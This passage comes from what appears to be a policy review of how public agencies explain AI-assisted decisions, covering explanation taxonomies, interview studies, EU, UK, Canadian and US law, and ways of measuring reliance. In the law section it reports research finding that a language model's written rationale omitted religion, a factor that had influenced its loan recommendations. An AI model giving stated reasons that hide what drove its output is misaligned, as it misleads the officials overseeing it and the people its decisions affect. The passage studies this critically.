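The taxonomy fits a benefit claim less well. Amarasinghe and colleagues illustrate it with early-warning systems, where a high score leads to something like counselling or an inspection. A benefits office must also decide what people are entitled to, but the taxonomy's five purposes don't include establishing the facts or applying a statute. The taxonomy also groups the people who approve a system with those who audit it, and it includes the person affected by a disputed decision but not the tribunal that hears the dispute.

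The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, and the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute, start from the content of an explanation. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes *process-based* explanations, which describe how an organisation designed and governs its system, from *outcome-based* ones, which describe what happened in one decision. It then names six types:

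- rationale: why the decision came out as it did
- responsibility: who developed and manages the system, and whom to contact for a human review
- data: what data went into the decision, and how
- fairness: what the organisation did to avoid bias, and whether it treated this person equitably
- safety and performance: what it did to make the system accurate, secure and reliable
- impact: how it considered and monitors the effects on people and on society

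Each type of explanation can be process-based or outcome-based. For the benefit claim, a process-based data explanation would describe how the office collected and checked the records behind the points table. This would be more useful to an auditor than to the claimant. An outcome-based one would tell the claimant that her file dates the income change to May, which she could correct at once.

The ICO describes the rationale type as the reasons that led to a decision, but asks organisations to support it by showing which features and parameters mattered most in the model. Conflating the two makes this type harder to use in a public office. For the claimant, the features that mattered most are the three entries behind her score, and none of them is a legal ground for recovering money. The guidance partly makes up for this by requiring the organisation, where a person was meaningfully involved,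 to also explain how and why that person reached the judgement.

*Explaining Decisions Made With AI* (Leslie and Briggs, 2021), a workbook that summarises the guidance, notes that the guidance is not a statutory code and that any organisation can use it. That breadth is a drawback for public agencies, because none of the six types of explanation covers the statute that gives an agency its power to decide. The guidance appeared in May 2020, before the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed British data-protection law.

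A third approach comes from engineering. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) is meant to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. It separates four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each can be anything from fully manual to fully automatic. A benefits office might automate the acquisition of information by pulling income records from the tax authority, and the analysis by scoring the claim or summarising the file. It might leave the decision to an official but let a program stop the payments once she has decided to end them.

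The map separates fact-finding from determination because an official who makes every final choice herself may still depend entirely on automated analysis, as the official in the example did. The five-level scale that Van Rooy borrows would miss this dependence, since it ranks systems by who acts or approves, not by who prepared the information. But neither scheme includes the claimant, the tribunal or the auditor, so neither gives guidance on what to tell them.

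Roles can also be too coarse a guide to who needs which explanation. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) instead classifies people by what they know and the context in which they learned it. Two caseworkers with the same job may need different explanations if one has studied statistics and the other has spent twenty years visiting families. The paper also treats the phases of a system's life as loose and repeating, because a user who reports a fault becomes part of its development. The seven stages need the same flexibility, since an audit can send an agency back to adoption, and an office that examines every application has no case selection stage.

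### Which parts rest on interviews, law or argument

The rows on adoption, case selection and fact-finding have the most evidence from officials. For the master's thesis *Elucidating a ‘black-box’ transcends explaining the algorithm*, Rajiv (2023) interviewed sixteen people at two Dutch national bodies with supervisory tasks. They were managers, data scientists and the officials who would use the models.

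Four of the five managers thought the exact workings of a model were not very important to them. Managers asked about its likely impact, bias, and where the data came from. They also wanted proof that it worked, and one suggested comparing results with and without the model. Another said people can use a model without understanding it, as they do a car, but added that an inspector does need to know what data went in. One who had taken part in a pilot reported outputs that fell outside the body's jurisdiction and asked for legal advice on what to do with them. That question belongs to the determination stage, and explaining how the model works would not have answered it.

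The data scientists had built a dashboard around Shapley values, with features that they considered indispensable but the officials thought they would never use. The dashboard did not become part of regular work. One data scientist suspected that giving officials more information increased their confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what supports an existing view. One official pointed out that some decisions cannot wait three days for an explanation. Another found the explanations sufficient during the pilot because officials could quickly ask the data scientists where an output came from, but expected this to stop once many more people used the system. An agency that tests explanations only in a small pilot may therefore overestimate how well they will work in wider use.

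Only four of the sixteen people Rajiv interviewed were officials who would use the models, and all four worked for the same body. He interviewed nobody affected by the decisions. None of the respondents raised contestability, the possibility of challenging a decision, and only two knew the term when asked. The thesis is good evidence that managers and front-line officials ask different questions, but it provides almost no evidence about appeals.

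Other interviews suggest the same thing. In *Thoughtful Adoption of NLP for Civic Participation* (2024), a study of language software for public participation, public servants expected to act as reviewers. They wanted to see the raw data and correct the analysis, and thought a basic understanding of the algorithm was enough. Politicians were more likely to talk about opening the data and code to the public or outside reviewers. Public servants and politicians may therefore have different needs, even if both count as "the person who approves the system."

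Fact-finding may involve several people too. *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, by Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller, draws on a workshop with 35 Danish caseworkers and describes documentation as collaborative work. A note that one caseworker understands may mislead the colleague who takes over the file, whether or not they use AI. *Automate, Assist, Avoid* (2026), a study of caseworkers at a Finnish public institution, divides their decision-making into sub-tasks and stresses that the process varies considerably between contexts. An agency should therefore check the seven stages against its own work before designing anything around them.

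The law determines most of what to explain at notice and appeal, and at determination it requires that the decision have a legal basis. Automated decisions from Kela, Finland's benefits agency, give one example of what a letter can contain. They state that a program made the decision, where the customer can get more information and how to appeal. But Kela automates only decisions that follow from legislation and clear facts, and uses no machine learning for them, so its letters don't show how to explain a statistical score. *Information That Matters* (2024) collected questions from affected people about a system's data, context, use and technical specifications, a wider range than a decision letter usually covers.

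The rest of the map, including the estimated times, most of the harms and nearly all of the audit row, is based on argument rather than evidence. Even the better-supported rows rely on what officials say they need, and the explanations people ask for may not help them. Amarasinghe and colleagues concluded in 2020 that no explanation method had been properly validated for any of their five purposes. They call for tests that combine a real policy problem, real data and the people who do the job.

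### A selection score that returns at determination

Agencies sometimes use a system at a stage other than the one they bought it for. Suppose the official who decides the benefit claim sees "45 points, high risk" at the top of the file. She has found an income change, which is one of the entries that produced the score. The score seems to confirm that something is wrong, but if she treats it and the income change as separate evidence, she counts the same fact twice.

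The flag also depends on factors unrelated to the claimant. Agencies often select as many cases as their staff can handle. In one mental health programme that Amarasinghe and colleagues mention, staff could reach only 200 people at a time. If the benefits office lost some reviewers and raised its threshold to 46 points, this claim would no longer be flagged, even though nothing about it had changed. "The system selected this claim" is a fair explanation of why the file is on a caseworker's desk, but it is worthless as evidence of an overpayment.

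Estonia's unemployment insurance fund uses one score for two purposes by design. *Explaining It Your Way* (Weitz, Schlagowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the fund's OTT system, which estimates the chance that an unemployed person will find a job within 180 days. Employment consultants use the score to allocate case managers' time, and case managers use it with individual clients to choose measures, such as language training or a driving licence.

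The two uses share a forecast, and Weitz and colleagues regard them as relatively similar. But an agency distributing staff time needs to know who is likely to remain unemployed, and it can't choose a measure without knowing what would help. One factor in the model is having a driving licence. People with licences may find work sooner for other reasons, such as living in a household that can afford a car, in which case driving lessons would help less than one would expect from the model.

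Amarasinghe and colleagues warn that such explanations are not truly causal. Their police example suggests that people can sensibly use them to decide what to check, then base any action on the records. In the example, an explanation draws attention to the kinds of calls an officer has recently attended. Someone then checks the records, finds that the officer has regularly gone to high-stress incidents, and considers giving the officer lighter duties.

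A score may also affect only some decisions. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones. An agency that measured only the average influence of its score could conclude that officials ignore it, and overlook the families whose cases it strongly affects.

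One remedy is to hide the score from the official who decides the case. In the benefit claim she loses nothing, since she can see the payslips and addresses herself. The loss would be greater in child welfare, where the official has to judge a danger and a forecast may be relevant. If the agency does show the score, the official needs to know what outcome it predicts, which population it was tested on, and which facts in the file it already includes. The agency should also treat using the score to decide cases as a new adoption decision, because a test of how well it selects cases does not show that it is good evidence for deciding them.

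### One assistant at four stages

A language-model assistant can serve several stages of a decision from the start. *Empowering Social Service with AI* (2025) describes work with social service staff on a generative tool for documentation, assessment and supervision. In the benefits office, one assistant could summarise the file, propose an outcome, draft the letter and write the office's reply to the appeal.

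Suppose the assistant does all four tasks in the claimant's case. It leaves the March email out of the summary, so it proposes recovering the money, writes in the letter that she reported late, and defends that claim in the reply to her appeal. An official who reads all four documents may take their agreement as confirmation, but the last three are based on the mistake in the first. A general description of how the assistant works, attached to every output, would not help anyone find that mistake.

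Each output therefore needs its own check. Someone has to compare the summary with the correspondence, and the proposed outcome with the rule. The official has to make sure the letter gives her actual reasons for the decision. The person handling the appeal has to start again from the original documents.

An agency has to test an AI assistant on each task separately at adoption, because good results at one task don't guarantee good results at another. An agency that approves an assistant because it writes clear letters doesn't yet know how well it finds rules. AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI projects persist in public administration* reports on nearly a year and a half of fieldwork in Finland around an assistant meant to help claims specialists navigate scattered, changing guidance. The project continued even though the tool did not perform as promised.

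The stages can also merge. An official might ask the assistant, in a single request, whether a woman was overpaid and what the letter should tell her. The answer would combine fact-finding, determination and notice, so the official would see a proposed outcome before confirming the facts. An agency can prevent this by making the assistant stop after the summary until the official has checked it. Checking takes up some of the time the assistant was supposed to save, so this pause makes most sense for decisions that could harm the claimant.

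Keeping one record for everyone would reduce the work. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) argues that needs for transparency arise throughout a system's life, and that recording explanatory information in a structured way lets different people reuse it. For the assistant, the record could list the task, the documents it read, the model version and the changes the official made. The claimant would need a short extract, the tribunal would need the entries for her case, and the auditor would need the entries for all cases. But a shared record has the same weakness as the shared summary. If it lists the March email as read when the assistant skipped it, everyone who relies on the record will be wrong about that, so the tribunal still needs the correspondence itself.

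## What does the law require agencies to explain?

The claimant in the benefits example received an order to repay part of her April benefit. The first rule that applies to the order is the *duty to give reasons*, which requires a public body to justify its decision to the person affected. She may also have newer rights under data protection law and, in the EU, under the AI Act.

### The duty to give reasons

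The duty to explain a decision varies by country. The Danish Public Administration Act requires an agency to cite the rules it applied and, if it had discretion, to give its main considerations. Where necessary, the agency must also summarise the facts it treated as essential. German and French law also require agencies to give the main factual and legal grounds. Britain has no general duty to give reasons, but many statutes require them for particular decisions, and courts sometimes require them as a matter of fairness. In *South Bucks v Porter* (2004), the House of Lords held that reasons may be brief but must let the reader understand why the decision-maker reached its conclusions on the main issues in dispute.

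Danish municipalities, for example, compensate parents who lose earnings because they care at home for a child with a serious, chronic or long-term illness. A municipality that refuses a parent because the illness is not serious has to name the illness, set out what the statute treats as serious and explain why this child's condition does not qualify, rather than only state that conclusion. It may use a standard paragraph if it connects the paragraph to the child's case.

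With written reasons for a refusal, the parent can decide whether to appeal and which medical evidence to send, and a court can check the refusal against the statute. While writing the reasons, the official may also notice that the file doesn't support the conclusion. But an agency usually owes no reasons when it gives an applicant everything she asked for, so when a program wrongly approves a claim, there is usually no written explanation for anyone to question.

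The duty to give reasons has sometimes been weaker for automated decisions. Section 39 of Germany's 1976 Administrative Procedure Act lets an authority omit the reasons for decisions it issues with automatic equipment if the circumstances of the case do not require them.

### Is the human standard enough?

Slosser, Olsen and Hildebrandt, who proposed the test with two anonymous drafts, argue that a decision made with AI should meet the same standard as a human one, because people need to know its legal grounds, not its causes, to challenge it. They add that under this standard the agency remains fully responsible for the decision and must answer questions about it in ordinary language.

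They also think the strength of the duty to explain should not depend on how the agency reached the decision. European administrative law generally calls for fuller reasons when a decision intrudes more on someone's life or when the official had more discretion. If the duty depended on the use of a computer, an agency might have to explain a program's refusal of a parking permit more fully than an unaided official's decision to take a child into care.

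The main objection is that officials can write adequate reasons after following an output they don't understand. Suppose a program recommends refusing the Danish parent, and the official doesn't know why. She finds a doctor's letter that describes the child's condition as stable, and writes that the illness is therefore not serious. In the refusal, she has stated the illness, the provision and the link between them. If the program had recommended approval, she might have cited the same letter to show that the illness was long-term.

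Defenders of the human standard can reply that officials have always been able to decide on impulse and find reasons afterwards. The parent can still challenge the stated reasons, and if the illness meets the statutory test, she should win on appeal, whatever prompted the refusal. This reply works well when the law allows only one correct answer, but is weaker when an official could lawfully decide either way. An appeal body that reviews only legality may then let the decision stand, so the program's recommendation may have determined the outcome without anyone having to defend it.

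The causes of a decision also matter in law more often than the case for a human standard implies. Courts annul decisions that officials made out of bias, for an improper purpose or on irrelevant grounds, and Danish law requires the stated grounds to be the true ones. Lawyers can try to prove such faults with emails, notes and testimony. An official who followed an opaque recommendation can't testify about what produced it, and a language model's written rationale may omit a factor that influenced its recommendation, as Arcuschin and colleagues found with religion in loan applications. A biased model can also affect every file in the office rather than just one official's files.

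So the human standard is right for the letter to the parent, but an agency also needs to explain and test the system itself. *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, an article on EU administrative law that predates the final AI Act, reaches a similar conclusion. It calls the duty to give reasons a useful starting point that leaves several points unclear, and finds that neither the data protection rules for EU institutions nor the draft AI Act clarified them.

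Dutch and French rules go further, because they can apply to programs that only contribute to a decision. In 2017 the Dutch Council of State ruled on permits that relied on AERIUS, a program that calculates nitrogen pollution. It required the authorities to publish the program's choices, data and assumptions without being asked, because people otherwise could not contest the decisions. Under a French law of 2016, an agency must state in its decision that an algorithm contributed. If the person asks, the agency must also explain how much the algorithm contributed, which data it used, and the parameters and any weights it applied to their case.

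### The right to meaningful information under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects. Article 15 lets the person affected request "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the person's own result.

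In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in February 2025 that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every computing step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

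The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how much the result would have changed if the data had been different. In the benefits example, the claimant would not learn from this kind of counterfactual explanation whether she owed any money.

The judgment also limits the use of trade secrets as a reason to withhold information. A company that considers some of the information secret must submit it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. An agency that buys a scoring program therefore can't reject a request merely because its contract with the supplier is confidential.

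For most public agencies, the hard question is whether their decisions count as automated. The EU Court of Justice interpreted "automated decision" broadly in *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about a German credit agency whose scores banks used to assess loan applications. It held that the score itself was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led the bank to refuse the loan.

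By the same logic, a benefit score might count as an automated decision if officials nearly always follow it. An agency then needs to know how often its officials depart from the score to work out what it must explain. In the claimant's case, the score only selected the file, and an official relied on payslips and correspondence, so the right to an explanation of the logic probably does not apply. She can still request a copy of her personal data, which should include the May date that the clerk recorded by mistake, and ask the office to correct the date.

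### What the AI Act adds

Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply to *high-risk* systems. Its Annex III lists sensitive uses, including public authorities' use of programs to assess eligibility for essential benefits or to reclaim them. The *provider* develops the system or has it developed, and the *deployer* (the office, in the benefits example) uses it. The Act does not cover programs that only execute rules written by people, so Trelleborg's software probably falls outside it even though it decides claims.

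Article 13 (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*) requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers, such as government agencies, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Before the system goes into use, the provider must also give the agency instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. The instructions must describe any features that help explain an output, but only "where applicable", so Article 13 doesn't guarantee an explanation for each case.

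Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires bodies governed by public law, and private bodies that provide public services, to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights when they adopt it (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The assessment covers how the agency will use the system, who could be harmed, how people will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong. The agency must report the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. It does not have to give the people affected a copy of the full assessment.

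The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a 2026 law that amended the Act, kept the assessment but lets agencies refer to parts of their existing data protection assessment. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, warns that some may use this to avoid a proper assessment. The concern is reasonable because some harms have little to do with personal data. For example, a program could apply a benefit rule wrongly to everyone while handling their data correctly.

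Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design the system so that the officials who oversee it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output and overrule it. Under *Article 26* (AI Act Service Desk), the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Neither article guarantees officials the time to check each case.

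Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies to AI systems in general. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they now only have to support the development of AI literacy and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

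The AI Act gives the person affected two separate rights. Article 26 requires the deployer to tell her that it is using a high-risk system listed in Annex III, even if the system only assists with the decision. Article 86 lets her obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). She has this right to an explanation only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 exempts systems for critical infrastructure. It also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR takes precedence where the two overlap.

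Article 86 can apply to a system that only advises, since it covers decisions that the deployer takes "on the basis of the output". It is unclear how much the output must influence the decision. Recital 171, which helps courts interpret the article, refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output. If an official glances at a risk score before reading someone's payslips, her decision may not be based "mainly" on the score, even though it influenced what she looked for.

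Some assistants may avoid the high-risk rules. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a preparatory task. Systems that profile people never qualify for this exception. The supplier of the tool that left out the March email could argue that a summary is preparatory, even though the official relied on it to find that the report was late. Providers that use the exception must still register their systems, but EDRi notes that the public entry no longer has to include their reasons for using it.

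### Did the right to an explanation move with the other duties?

The Omnibus appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, before most of the AI Act's remaining provisions were due to apply on 2 August. It postponed Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, which include Articles 13, 14, 26 and 27. For the uses in Annex III, those sections now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the adopted text from the Council of the European Union.

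Article 86's application date did not change. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the amended application rule, which keeps 2 August 2026 as the general date and makes no exception for Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. People have therefore had a formal right to an explanation since that date.

The right in Article 86 may have little effect yet, because it depends on a system being high-risk and the rules that define high-risk systems are in the postponed part of the Act. A claimant can argue that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which already lists the uses. The agency can reply that the list has no legal effect until the classification rules apply.

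The other obstacle is Article 111, the transitional rule for systems already in use. In the text from the Council of the European Union, the Act applies to operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems that predate the start of the postponed chapter only if those systems undergo significant design changes from that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Read literally, this would let a benefits office that installed its program in 2026 and never changed it refuse an Article 86 request until 2030. The wording gives agencies a serious argument for refusing, though a court might find that result odd because an office can explain a decision without redesigning its software.

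The postponement also means that a claimant may have a right to an explanation before the agency has to tell her that it used a high-risk system. The duty to tell her is in Article 26, so it does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. These dates do not affect the duty to give reasons or the GDPR.

### Canada, the United States and Britain

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is government policy, not a statute, and it binds most federal departments. It covers technology that "assists or replaces" human judgement in administrative decisions, including systems that follow fixed rules and systems that only advise. Before using a system, a department completes a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels, from little or brief impact to irreversible harm.

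The duties increase with the level. At the lowest level, the department may explain common results in general terms, for example on a website. At the two highest, the department must provide an explanation with every refusal of a benefit and every regulatory action, and a human must make the final decision. The explanation covers the system's role, the data and criteria it used, its output, the main factors behind the decision and, where appropriate, how to challenge it. The directive requires both an explanation of the model and reasons for the decision, and lists them as separate items.

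The current US guidance is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It treats AI as high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for decisions or actions with significant effects on rights or safety. A system can meet that test even if an official signs the decision. Federal agencies must test high-impact systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, and train operators to interpret the output. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the systems, unless they obtained a waiver.

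The memorandum requires less for the person affected. Agencies must offer timely human review and, where appropriate, a chance to appeal, but there is no general right to an explanation of the model. The 2024 memorandum that it replaced also required agencies to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them, but the new list of minimum practices omits this requirement. Someone entitled to a review may therefore not request it because she doesn't know that AI contributed to the decision.

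Other American law partly fills this gap. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, federal agencies must usually give brief reasons when they deny a written request. State agencies, which run many benefits programmes, fall outside the federal memorandum but must respect the constitutional right to due process. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), a federal appeals court upheld an injunction against Idaho's Medicaid agency, which had reduced care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities without adequately explaining why.

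Britain changed its rules with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. The Act made it easier to automate decisions unless they involve sensitive data, such as health records. For every significant automated decision, the agency must give the person information about it and allow her to comment, to obtain human intervention and to contest the result. A decision counts as automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement". The rules therefore don't cover a tool that only advises an official, as long as the official does more than approve its output.

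Two other British rules do apply to such tools. Government policy, though not statute, requires central government departments to publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public. Public bodies also have a statutory duty to consider equality. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased. Officers checked each match before acting, but the court held that this did not fulfil the duty.

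| Rule | Who owes what to whom | When | Does it reach tools that only advise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to give reasons | Agency owes the person affected the facts and law behind the decision | At notice, under existing law | Yes, but it covers the decision and not usually the tool |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Agency owes the person an intelligible account of how it used her data to reach the result | On request, now | Only if the decision draws strongly on the output |
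| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Provider owes the agency usable information and a system that officials can oversee | From December 2027; older public-sector systems by August 2030 | Yes, if high-risk |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Agency owes officials training and support, and owes the person notice that it uses the system | Same dates | Yes, if high-risk |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Agency owes the regulator an assessment of the impact on fundamental rights | Before first use, same dates | Yes, if high-risk |
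| AI Act, Article 86 | Agency owes the person an account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | On request, formally since August 2026 | Yes, if high-risk and the decision rests on the output |
| Canada's directive | Federal department owes the client an explanation that depends on the impact level | Now | Yes |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agency owes its operators training, and owes the person human review and, where appropriate, an appeal | Since April 2026 at the latest | Yes, if the output is a principal basis for the decision |
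| UK data protection law | Agency owes the person information and a way to contest the decision | Since February 2026 | No, if human involvement is meaningful |

### The stages with the weakest rules

Most of these rights apply only after an agency makes a decision, so they give little help to people whom a program selects for investigation. When an office opens a file, it usually has not yet made a decision that it must explain. If the investigation finds nothing, the person may never learn that a program selected her. A model that sends investigators to one neighbourhood far more often than others could therefore burden thousands of people without giving any of them a decision to appeal.

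In 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system that linked records from several agencies to flag possible fraud. The government had not disclosed the risk model, and people did not automatically learn that SyRI had flagged them. The court held that a risk report could significantly affect someone's private life even before any penalty, and that the legislation violated the right to respect for private life because it lacked adequate safeguards. But the ruling concerned the legislation as a whole and did not create a general right to know why a system selected someone.

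Fact-finding has a similar gap. None of the rules in the table expressly requires an agency to tell the claimant which documents an assistant read or left out. The duty to give reasons helps her spot a false statement in the letter, but it helps less if the assistant left out something she doesn't know is relevant, such as an exception to the rule.

An appeal body can generally examine the decision and the agency's file, but the file may not contain the output that the official saw. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, if the logs are under their control. An appeal can take longer than that, and a log may record when the official used the system but not the output she saw.

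Audit rules mostly require agencies to report to regulators or to others inside the government. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to monitor their systems and report risks and serious incidents, but not to publish how often officials overrule the system or how often appeals succeed. A claimant who suspects that an agency's system makes the same mistake in many cases would have to find the other cases herself.

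## How can one tell whether explanations improve joint decisions?

The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that officials can interpret and overrule the output. To find out whether officials then decide better, evaluators have to compare their decisions with the right answers. The simplest measure is *joint accuracy*, the share of cases that an official gets right with the AI's help. But joint accuracy can rise because officials have become less careful, so what they do when they disagree with the AI also matters.

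### An example with 100 claims

Suppose a benefits office takes 100 old claims whose correct outcome it has since established. An official decides each claim on her own, and the AI gives its answer separately. Both are right in 60 claims, only the AI in 20, only the official in 10, and neither in 10. In total, the official is right in 70 claims and the AI in 80.

She then sees the AI's answers and may change her own. Assume that she stays right in the first 60 claims and wrong in the last 10, so only the other 30 matter. Without explanations, she adopts the AI's answer in 12 of the 20 claims where only the AI is right. She also adopts it in 4 of the 10 where only she was right, and keeps her correct answer in the other 6. She ends up with 60 + 12 + 6 = 78 correct decisions.

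The office then tries two kinds of explanation. The first is a confidently worded paragraph that makes any answer sound plausible. The second shows which payslip and which rule the answer depends on, so the official can look them up.

| What the official sees | Correct AI answers adopted (of 20) | AI errors caught (of 10) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer only | 12 | 6 | 78 |
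| AI answer with a persuasive explanation | 17 | 2 | 79 |
| AI answer with an explanation that helps checking | 15 | 9 | 84 |

With the persuasive explanation, the official makes one more correct decision, but she now catches only 2 of the AI's errors instead of 6. She is close to following the AI every time, which would give her 80. A simple sum shows how her choices affect the total:

$$\text{joint accuracy} = \text{AI accuracy} + \text{AI errors caught} - \text{correct AI answers rejected}$$

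This gives 80 + 6 − 8 = 78 without explanations, 80 + 2 − 3 = 79 with the persuasive ones and 80 + 9 − 5 = 84 with those that help checking. Complementary performance means that the official and the AI together do better than either does alone. To achieve it, the official must catch more errors than the number of correct answers she rejects, and she does so only with the explanations that help checking.

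Measuring appropriate reliance requires two figures: how often the official accepts the AI's answer on claims where only the AI was right, and how often the official keeps their own answer on claims where only they were right. Without explanations, both figures are 60%. They become 85% and 20% with the persuasive explanation, and 75% and 90% with the explanation that helps with checking.

Joint accuracy alone can't distinguish these patterns. As *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) points out, the same gain can come from adopting correct advice more often or from telling correct from incorrect advice more reliably. If the official adopted 12 correct answers and caught 7 errors, she would be right in 79 claims, the same total as with the persuasive explanation.

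The difference matters when the AI gets worse, for example after a change in the benefit rules. Suppose the AI alone is right in 10 claims and the official alone in 20. If she kept the same habits, she would still get 78 right without explanations, but only 72 or 73 with the persuasive ones. An agency that had looked only at the earlier rise from 78 to 79 would not expect this drop.

Some experiments report results separately for cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed participants an AI's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions that the AI had answered correctly. It rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance, on the 76 that the AI had answered wrongly. The paper interprets the gap as overreliance, but any useful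 advice helps more when it is right. A fall in accuracy on the 76 questions would have been stronger evidence of overreliance.

### Why trust, satisfaction and understanding are poor substitutes

Officials can trust a system more, like its explanations more and understand better how it works without making better decisions, so asking about these things is easier than measuring decisions but cannot replace it. An official who adopts nearly every answer may trust the AI more than one who checks them, and may be more satisfied because she has less work to do.

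*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a paper on how AI affects people's judgement of their own abilities, describes research in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The paper adds that an explanation can improve people's self-assessment when it shows how the model's reasoning differs from their own. An agency therefore can't predict the effect of an explanation from its length or how clear it seems.

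Understanding is closer to what an official needs, since she has to know what a program counts as unemployment to notice that it includes parental leave. But she could pass a test on the whole points table and still not know that a clerk had entered the wrong date. A test of understanding can help identify why an explanation failed, but it can't show that decisions improved.

### Comparing the AI with and without explanations

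To measure what explanations add, researchers have to compare officials who see the AI's answer and an explanation with officials who see only the answer. In the benefits example, the official gets 70 claims right alone, 78 with the AI's answer, and 79 with the answer and a persuasive explanation, so the explanation accounts for only 1 of the 9 extra correct decisions.

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) compared all three conditions on two real datasets. The AI's predictions generally made people more accurate, but there was no conclusive evidence that adding explanations improved accuracy further. The paper notes that without the prediction-only group, one could reasonably but wrongly have concluded that explanations improved decisions.

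Researchers should show both groups the same cases and AI outputs, and randomly choose who also sees explanations. It also helps if everyone gives a first answer before seeing the AI's, so that researchers can tell whether someone who agrees with the AI changed her mind or already thought so. Giving a first answer may affect how people use the AI's advice, so both groups have to do it.

The test also needs enough AI errors. In the 74 papers on human-AI combinations reviewed in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026), participants completed a median of 30 tasks in one session. At the rates in the benefits example, 30 tasks would include only three AI errors that the person would have avoided alone. A study therefore needs many participants to measure reliably how often people catch such errors.

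### What the pooled experiments show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a *meta-analysis*, a study that combines the results of many experiments. It covers 106 experiments from 74 papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments produced 370 separate results.

To compare tasks as different as reading X-rays and spotting fake reviews, they used *Hedges' g*, which divides the difference between two average scores by how much scores vary among participants. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64. But people with AI did worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better, with a g of −0.23 (95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07), so the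 combination did not achieve complementary performance.

Explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI systems performed together. The combinations did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, scoring −0.25 with explanations (142 results) and −0.21 without (228 results). They did better than people alone, scoring 0.62 with explanations and 0.65 without.

These figures mostly compare different experiments, so they are limited evidence about the effect of explanations. If researchers tended to add explanations to harder tasks, for example, the average could hide a real benefit. The results also varied far more than chance would explain, and an average near zero can include some explanations that help and others that harm. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to focus less on explanations and more on the type of task, the division of work,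 and how well people and AI each perform alone. That advice is sensible for finding the largest average effects, but an agency that has to explain its system still needs to know which kind of explanation to choose.

*Explain To Decide* (2023) describes an earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and co-authors (2022), which covered 44 studies from nine papers. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports that AI assistance improved performance in the pooled studies, but that adding explanations to the predictions had no further effect. The comparison between predictions with and without explanations is the more relevant one, though nine papers are a small basis for it. *Explain To Decide* adds that explanations worked better for text than for data in tables. Benefit scores usually come from tables.

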